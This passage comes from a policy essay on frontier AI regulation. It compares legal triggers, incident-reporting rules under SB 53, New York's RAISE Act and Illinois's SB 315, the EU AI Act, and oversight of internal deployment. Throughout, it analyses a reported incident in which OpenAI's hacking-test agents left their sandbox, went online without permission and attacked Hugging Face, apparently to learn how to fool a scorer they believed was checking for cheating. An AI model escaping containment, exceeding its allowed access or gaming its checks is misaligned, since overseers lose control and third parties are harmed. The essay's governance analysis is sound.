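In the example of the clinics, suppose a company develops a model with these hacking skills and keeps it from the public. If an equally skilled open model appears four to seven months later, the company's restraint delays an added risk of $16 million a year for that period, avoiding $5.3 million to $9.3 million in losses. A gap of six to ten months would have avoided $8 million to $13.3 million. But if the clinics use the delay to improve their defences, their losses will also be $12 million a year lower once the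 open model arrives. Much of the value of the delay therefore depends on what other people do with it.

A shorter gap also makes it easier for a developer to argue that its model adds little, because something similar will soon be free to download. But the gap is an average over particular tests and may not hold for the next model, which weakens the argument. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that Kimi K3, a model released in July and due to become open, performed significantly below the most recent frontier models.

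Models with equal skills can also pose different risks. The Decoder notes that open models are much cheaper to run and have safeguards that are easy to bypass. An open model that only matches last winter's closed one can therefore still add to the danger. Its skills can change after release, too. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* points out that further training by users can weaken a model's protections, so a comparison on the day of release cannot determine how much harm may follow.

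### Warnings and forecasts

A success in a test is better evidence than a failure, because a low score may mean that the model lacks the skill, or only that the testers used a poor harness or stopped too early. Mythos Preview failed on Cooling Tower in April, but a later version of the same model succeeded within weeks.

A model's success on a test is stronger evidence of danger when the test closely resembles the harmful act. In a simulated cyberattack, the model does what it would do in a real one, but faces fewer obstacles. Answering questions about viruses is much less like growing one, and the laboratory trial showed how much can go wrong in between. High scores are therefore a stronger warning about hacking than about biological weapons. But biological weapons could kill far more people, so a weaker warning may still justify precautions.

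AISI's result of 6 in 10 estimates only one term in the formula for risk, the chance of harm given exposure, and only for one kind of undefended network. Forecasting harm also requires knowing how many criminals will get access to such a model, how many companies have networks as weak as the simulated one, and how much a successful attack would cost. An insurer setting prices would need all of these figures, and most of them concern people and organisations rather than the model.

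The epistemic claim therefore holds for forecasts but not for warnings. A tester who specifies only an attack can establish that a model has a dangerous skill, but can't calculate the expected harm from it. Organisations can make some decisions without that calculation. After its tests in April, AISI advised organisations to install security updates, control access to their systems and keep thorough logs, without knowing who, if anyone, would use such models against them.

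## What each answer implies for rules on frontier AI

Each view of where AI harm comes from suits a different legal trigger, meaning the fact that brings a duty into force. The trigger determines who has to comply and from when. The duty itself is a separate question, and could be anything from filing a one-page report to stopping work.

| Where harm comes from | Trigger | When the duty starts | Who has it |
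|---|---|---|---|
| The context of use | A listed application, such as ranking job applicants | When someone puts a system to that use | The business using the system, and sometimes its supplier |
| A dangerous capability | A test result, or training compute as a proxy | When a model has the capability or might have it, even in storage | The developer |
| Behaviour nobody intended | Running a model with tools, including in training, testing and internal deployment | At the first such run | Whoever runs the model, which at first is the developer |
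| Model and setting together | An organisation's control over both | When the organisation starts frontier work | The developer as an organisation, with separate duties for customers who build their own settings |

If danger depends on how a model's tendencies combine with its permissions, the barriers around it and the staff who watch it, then facts about the model alone or the application alone are a poor basis for deciding when a rule applies. But one organisation often controls all of these factors, as OpenAI did in the test that led to the attack on Hugging Face.

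These pairings do not always hold. Someone who regards a capability as a hazard might still prefer a law triggered by a company's spending, because more people are qualified to check a company's accounts than to check what a system can do.

### Triggers based on uses and models

Supporters of use-based rules often argue that they cost less because developers can experiment freely. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment think tank, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) reply that such rules can cost more because they cover so many people. Their example is HB 1709, a bill that Texas legislators considered until March 2025. It would have required developers, distributors and all business users except small ones to write risk plans and impact assessments for AI systems whose decisions could materially affect a consumer's access to jobs, banking, insurance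 and other services.

The bill's definition of a decision included the small choices that lead up to a final one. A company that advertised a job on social media might therefore have had to assess the algorithm that determined who saw the advertisement. A sensible judge might have rejected that reading, but the company could not have counted on that outcome.

Suppose that each year a rule on AI use costs 500,000 businesses $2,000 each, and a rule on AI developers costs eight companies $20 million each. The first rule costs $1 billion in total and the second $160 million, though each developer pays 10,000 times as much as each business. These figures are invented, but Ball and Ramakrishnan put the number of American companies at the frontier at only five to ten. The comparison is fair only if both rules address the same harm. Requiring developers to test models for hacking ability doesn't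 help a job applicant whom a biased program ranks too low, so a government might reasonably adopt both rules.

Use-based rules are also a poor remedy for misalignment because they rely on customers to prevent harm. Customers can rarely detect a tendency that a model acquired in training, and they may be its victims, for example if the model defrauds them.

Model-based rules need a way to measure capability, and training compute is an imperfect one. SB 1047, the Californian bill that Newsom vetoed, would have applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and later laws use the same figure. Ball and Ramakrishnan point to o1-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024 that almost certainly fell below that threshold but outperformed many frontier models in coding and mathematics. It did so by reasoning for longer before it answered, which uses computing power that a training-compute threshold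 doesn't count.

It is also unclear which computing counts toward a threshold. If a developer uses 8 × 10²⁵ operations to train a model and another 3 × 10²⁵ to generate its training text, the model exceeds a threshold of 10²⁶ only if both figures count. Developers also restart failed training runs, and lawmakers have to decide whether to count the failed runs. Two states could adopt the same threshold, answer these questions differently, and disagree about whether the same model is covered.

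A law could avoid proxies by using the dangerous capability as the trigger. But this would give developers one more reason not to test for it. Lawmakers can reduce that incentive by requiring a minimum set of tests, but they then need some other trigger to decide which developers must run them.

### Rules triggered by the developer

Ball and Ramakrishnan propose rules that apply to certain developers. Their sample wording covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on research and development of broadly capable AI models in the previous calendar year, or plans to spend that much in the current one. The law would address the company's activities as a whole, including how it trains, tests, stores and deploys models.

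Ball and Ramakrishnan think AI developers are more like banks than drug companies, because their products change constantly and depend on how the company behaves. American law regulates drugs largely one product at a time, and a drug that has left the factory does not usually become riskier because of what its maker does next. A bank offers its services continuously, and a failure in its procedures can make a safe product dangerous overnight, so regulators supervise the bank itself.

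Some dangers also don't come from any one model. An employee might sabotage a company's safety systems, or a foreign government might steal a training method and use it to build its own model. A company might have one model that is a skilled agent but knows nothing about making pathogens, and another that has that knowledge but is a poor agent. Each might pass a test alone, but the two together could be dangerous. The attack on Hugging Face was partly like this, because hundreds of agents built on one another's work.

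Ball and Ramakrishnan write that it is often unhelpful to call safety a model property, and that safety usually belongs to the systems and processes around the model. Narayanan and Kapoor argued much the same in 2024 and concluded that defences against misuse should lie mainly outside the model. Ball and Ramakrishnan conclude that governments should regulate the companies that build and run those systems. So someone can accept that safety depends on context and still reject use-based regulation of frontier AI.

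An organisation-based law also does not have to define what counts as a new model. Developers constantly retrain, combine and adjust models, so a law that requires a report on each new one has to say how much change makes a model new. Ball and Ramakrishnan propose that a covered company regularly report any major new capabilities or dangerous tendencies it has found, wherever it found them. The company would still have to judge what counts as major, but a mistake would leave a gap in one report rather than exempt the company from reporting at all, as a mistake about what counts as a new model can.

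A company might try to avoid the rules by splitting its research among subsidiaries so that none spends $1 billion. Courts and regulators can already treat related companies as one, for example in banking and labour law. There are also fewer than a dozen frontier developers, so it would be hard for one to do this unnoticed.

Ball and Ramakrishnan leave open the hardest question, which is what covered companies should have to do. They list possibilities that range from publishing information to the constant inspections that nuclear plants face, and say they might disagree with each other about the details. Two people could both support the $1 billion trigger even if one wanted to require an annual report and the other a licence for every training run.

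California adopted a mixture less than three months later, when Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes the vetoed SB 1047 as a stricter version of SB 53. The statute, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), combines two triggers. Anyone who trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations is a "frontier developer" and has some duties. A frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year is a "large" one and has more duties.

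Four invented companies show how the triggers differ.

| Company | SB 53 | Carnegie sample trigger | Texas HB 1709, as proposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sells a frontier model, earns $5 billion, spends $3 billion on AI research | All duties | Covered | Covered only for systems that affect access to jobs or services |
| Trains a frontier model for its own research, earns nothing, spends $2 billion | Must report serious incidents, but needs no safety framework | Covered | Not covered |
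| Trains a small model that is good at hacking, spends $50 million | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| Large bank that rents a model to judge loan applications | Not covered | Not covered | Covered |

The second company would worry people who fear misalignment, since it runs a frontier model every day but has no customers. SB 53 imposes lighter requirements on it because the law measures size by revenue, so a trigger based on spending would be better for such a company. Neither law covers the third company, which may be the most dangerous to a hospital with weak security.

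### The Hugging Face attack under use-based and European law

HB 1709 would not have applied to the attack on Hugging Face, which grew out of OpenAI's own test and involved no decision about a loan or a job. The EU AI Act's list of high-risk uses, which includes recruitment and credit scoring, does not cover the attack for the same reason. Such rules may still protect applicants and borrowers, but strict enforcement of them would not have made OpenAI secure its test.

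The AI Act also has a tier for general-purpose models with "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. This tier seems to fit the case much better, but the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. That exclusion seems to cover the research model behind most of the attack, so whether the tier applied might depend on the small minority of agents that ran GPT-5.6 Sol, which was on sale.

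The Act is also unclear about AI systems that a company builds for itself. Kwon and Casper point out in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) that one article exempts research, testing and development before a system goes on the market or into service, while another counts a company's "own use" as putting it into service. A system that helps a developer with its research could be exempt under the first article or covered under the second.

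The EU's Code of Practice, which developers can sign to show that they comply with the Act, goes further. Kwon and Casper report that signatories must assess risks throughout a model's life and report serious incidents, including serious cybersecurity breaches, even if they never release the model. On that reading, a signatory would have to report an attack like this one. But it must give regulators a detailed report on a model's capabilities only when it puts the model on the market. If the model stays inside the company, regulators mainly get a general description of its safety procedures, so they could learn of a break-in and still know little about the model behind it.

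### What counts as a critical safety incident

California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 define "critical safety incidents" identically and require frontier developers to report them. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, applied that definition to the Hugging Face attack and concluded that OpenAI might not have had to report it.

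| Reportable incident | Does the attack qualify? |
|---|---|
| Someone gains access to a frontier model's weights, changes them or takes them, and this causes death or injury | No, since nobody was hurt |
| A catastrophic risk comes to pass and does harm | No, since the damage was far too small |
| A developer loses control of a frontier model, causing death or injury | No, since nobody was hurt |
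| A frontier model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to bring this out, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk | Unclear |

An incident must meet several conditions to fall into the fourth category. Arnold and Llerena think the attack arguably fell outside what OpenAI had designed its test to bring out, since the company wanted to see agents exploit a specified program and did not plan an attack on another business. They were less sure about deception because, when they wrote in July, nobody outside OpenAI knew whether the agents had tried to hide anything.

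The evidence on deception became stronger in August, when outside investigators concluded that many agents attacked Hugging Face to learn how to fool a scorer that they wrongly believed was checking for cheating. But a lawyer could argue that planning to deceive a monitor that doesn't exist is not subverting the developer's monitoring. The agents did get around a real control when they left their sandbox, but doing so did not necessarily involve deception.

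Catastrophic risk is the hardest condition to meet. The laws define it as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve one of a few kinds of conduct, two of which resemble the attack: a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, and evading the developer's control. But Arnold and Llerena think an incident with little financial damage and no injuries falls far short of that scale. Someone could answer that agents able to break into one company could break into a more important one. A court would have to decide whether that satisfies the law.

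These definitions combine two views of where harm comes from. A catastrophic risk can arise from a developer's "development, storage, use, or deployment" of a model, so lawmakers accepted that a model can be dangerous before anyone uses it. Yet three of the four kinds of incident require actual harm. If a thief copied the weights of the world's most capable model without injuring anyone, the developer would not have to report the theft under the category that covers weights. Developers should have to report such a theft before anyone is hurt, because the stolen model could be used to cause harm later.

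California's legislators deliberately limited certain categories of incident in SB 53 to those that actually result in harm. A September 2025 analysis for the California State Assembly lists this limit among the bill's amendments. The change spares developers from reporting many small failures, but it also means that in those categories the state learns about a danger only after someone has died or been injured, when it would probably have heard about it anyway.

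Only California's law was in force in July. New York's takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026), and Carahsoft, a technology supplier, gives the same date for incident reporting in Illinois. Illinois and New York allow 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days in California, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). On 20 July, OpenAI connected the attack with its own test. If the reporting period had started that day, a report would have been due by 23 July under the 72-hour deadline and by 4 August under the 15-day deadline.

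OpenAI told the public on 21 July anyway. A mandatory report would probably have added little, because it only has to give the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description and, in California, whether the incident involved internal use. Arnold and Llerena most wanted OpenAI to say how hard the sandbox was to escape, what instructions the agents had and whether staff had seen warnings, and the report could have left all of that out.

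Another provision of SB 53 could matter more. It requires large frontier developers to publish and follow a safety framework that covers, among other things, risks from internal use and from models that circumvent oversight. If a company promised to isolate its hacking tests and failed to do so, it could break the law even without a reportable incident. But companies write their own frameworks, and a vague one is easier to comply with than a precise one. Amendments also cut the maximum civil penalty from $10 million to $1 million, according to a California Legislature bill analysis. That is less than 0.2% of a year's revenue for any company the framework rules cover.

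Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) adds an outside check by requiring large developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. The auditor can see unredacted documents, assesses the company's internal controls, and reports on whether the company has complied with its duties, including following its own framework. An auditor might notice a gap like the one at OpenAI, which monitored its employees' coding agents but not its hacking tests, but because audits are annual, this could happen months too late.

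### Reporting before anyone is hurt

Arnold and Llerena would base reporting on what can be learned from an incident. A developer would report events that were unexpected, that revealed advanced abilities in areas such as biology or hacking, or that exposed a failure of safety or security. Deception or loss of control would be enough to require a report, but a developer would not have to establish either before reporting. Under current laws, a company may have to finish a difficult investigation before it knows whether it must report anything. Investigators of the Hugging Face attack published their conclusions about the agents' motives 37 days after OpenAI identified its agents as the attackers.

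Such a rule might have mattered earlier in the year. By about 26 May, more than six weeks before the attack, a team at OpenAI had noticed that agents were getting onto the internet without permission. No law required the company to tell anyone, but under Arnold and Llerena's approach the unauthorised access would probably have been a reportable security failure. A good regulator might then have asked what OpenAI was doing to secure its other tests.

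The obvious objection to a broad rule is that agents do unexpected things all the time, and a company that had to write up each one within 72 hours would have less time to fix the cause. Arnold and Llerena accept this and suggest several ways to reduce the burden. A company could send a brief notice at first and a full account once it has dealt with the problem. It could report less urgent events periodically, or combine many of them in one anonymous summary. These measures would make a broad rule workable, although summaries may hide the one odd event that matters. A regulator therefore also needs the power to ask for details, as Arnold and Llerena recommend.

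They also want a minimum standard for risk assessments, because a company that must report whatever it finds has a reason to look less carefully. SB 53 is open to this problem because developers can reduce what they have to report by assessing less. It requires large developers to send the state a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that the developer chooses.

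Reports are useful only if someone who understands them can act on them. In California, reports go to the state's Office of Emergency Services, which must restrict those about internal use to staff who need to know. Arnold and Llerena worry that important findings could stay in a state agency that lacks the expertise or authority to respond, and want states to share them with the federal government and close allies. The secrecy has a purpose, since a report on a model's hacking skills or a company's weak defences would be valuable to criminals.

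### Inside the company

People who fear misalignment want oversight to begin well before release. In *The Hugging Face hack was just a matter of time* (2026), Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member who runs a research centre on technology and security at Georgetown University, calls internal use an enormous blind spot in current policy. She writes that no existing policy on frontier risks would have required anyone to tell the public or even the government about the attack. Her claim is too definite, because the fourth category of incident in SB 53 and the EU's Code of Practice could be read as requiring disclosure. But those readings are disputed, which makes any such duty a weak safeguard.

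Kwon and Casper find three gaps in the way American and European rules treat internal deployment.

California and New York require large developers to review their safeguards before they use a frontier model "extensively" inside the company, but neither law defines the word. It could refer to how many employees use the model, how many hours it runs or how much the company relies on its work. A research model that only a few employees use might not be covered, even if it can run more than a thousand agents at once.

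The second is timing, because a product usually changes when its maker releases a new version, whereas a company can retrain an internal model every day and keep giving it new tools. The European and state rules call for updates after significant changes, but largely let the company decide which changes are significant. If a model's score on a hacking test rises by 0.5% a day, no single day's change looks significant, but after 90 days the score is about 57% higher. Regulators could fix much of this problem by making companies compare each model with the last version they assessed instead of with yesterday's.

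Third, regulators may lack information about models that companies use only internally. When a company sells a model, customers, researchers and journalists find its faults. Nobody outside the company can do this for an internal model, so a regulator may not know there is anything to ask about. New York requires large developers to register, so officials know which companies to watch but not which models those companies have. California protects safety staff who report dangers, and they may be the only people able to reveal a violation.

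Developers can use a model internally before anyone else knows about it. Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues note in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* that Mythos Preview was available inside Anthropic for at least six weeks before the company announced it. Toner suggests running the tests developers now use before a release regularly, perhaps every quarter, on the best models inside the company.

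That would be a clear improvement, but a model could still go untested for its first six weeks. If tests take place every 13 weeks and a model appears at a random time, the chance of this is 7 in 13, or about 54%. Maheshwari and colleagues would also require a risk report whenever a developer starts to use a substantially more capable or riskier model internally. The two rules work better together because the scheduled test catches gradual changes and the extra report catches sudden ones.

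More testing would not have been enough to prevent the attack on Hugging Face, which happened during a test. A law that required frequent hacking tests without regulating how companies run them could cause more such accidents. Toner's longer-term proposals deal with this better. She points to biological laboratories, which must take stronger precautions with more dangerous materials. A similar rule for AI could require a company to show that its barriers are strong enough before it tests a highly capable agent with the safeguards off.

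She also suggests placing resident examiners inside AI companies, as regulators do at large banks. A permanent examiner with legal powers would not need the company's permission, as the outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack did. Governments would have to protect trade secrets and recruit skilled people who could usually earn more at the companies they examine. Banks and nuclear plants have accepted inspectors on similar terms, so confidentiality alone is a weak reason to refuse.

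Developers can fairly object that the line between development and use is unclear. An AI system that writes code for its successor is doing both research and useful work. If lawmakers exempt all research, companies can call almost anything research, but without any exemption, a student's harmless experiment might need a safety plan.

Kwon and Casper suggest asking what a system does and how it runs. Duties could begin when a company relies on a system for important work, connects it to sensitive machines or runs it with reduced safeguards. OpenAI's hacking test would have met the last condition whether or not anyone called it research. Regulators would have to trust companies to report these facts accurately. Duties could instead begin when the total computing power a company uses to run a model passes a set limit. That is easier to verify, but it would treat a million harmless summaries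 like a long series of attempted break-ins. If only large developers have these duties, as under the Carnegie proposal, a vague boundary matters much less because the student is exempt either way.

### Federal policy and the reach of any rule

Federal policy has focused on the release of models. Toner reports that the White House took a hands-off approach throughout 2025, but by July 2026 was in effect requiring companies to safety-test their most advanced models before releasing them widely. Testing before release makes sense for a government worried about hackers with new tools. It would not have affected the research model behind most of the attack, because OpenAI did not plan to release it.

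The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a bill that Senators Hawley and Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would go further on paper. Kwon and Casper explain that developers of advanced systems would have to give the Department of Energy their code, training data and model weights on request. The bill would also bar developers that did not comply from deploying their systems. But it defines deployment as giving access to someone outside the company, so the ban would not apply to a company that kept its system in-house. Officials would also need to know the system existed before they could ask for it.

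Federal rules could eventually replace part of the state laws, and one national rule would be cheaper for companies than several state ones. SB 53 allows California to accept compliance with a federal incident-reporting standard if that standard is equivalent or stricter. A standard that covered only released models would not qualify, because California's definition of an incident also covers unreleased ones.

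Opponents of all these rules argue that capable outsiders can ignore them. A California law doesn't bind a laboratory abroad, and it can't recall an open model that criminals have already downloaded. How much this matters depends on what the rule is meant to prevent. A rule meant to keep a skill away from criminals loses much of its value once an open model offers the same skill, which may take only months. But a rule meant to stop developers' own tests from damaging other people's computers still works for every developer it covers. A stronger barrier around OpenAI's test would have protected Hugging Face from OpenAI's agents even if no foreign laboratory had built one.

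Ball and Ramakrishnan admit that they have no very good answer for dangerous models from companies behind the frontier. Strict limits on who may possess or use such models would threaten personal liberty and might not work without close cooperation between countries. They recommend investing heavily in making critical infrastructure harder to attack, which is close to what Kapoor and Narayanan propose. They expect defenders to need frontier models for this work. California's SB 53 states that models from smaller companies may one day pose catastrophic risks, and that the state may then need another law.
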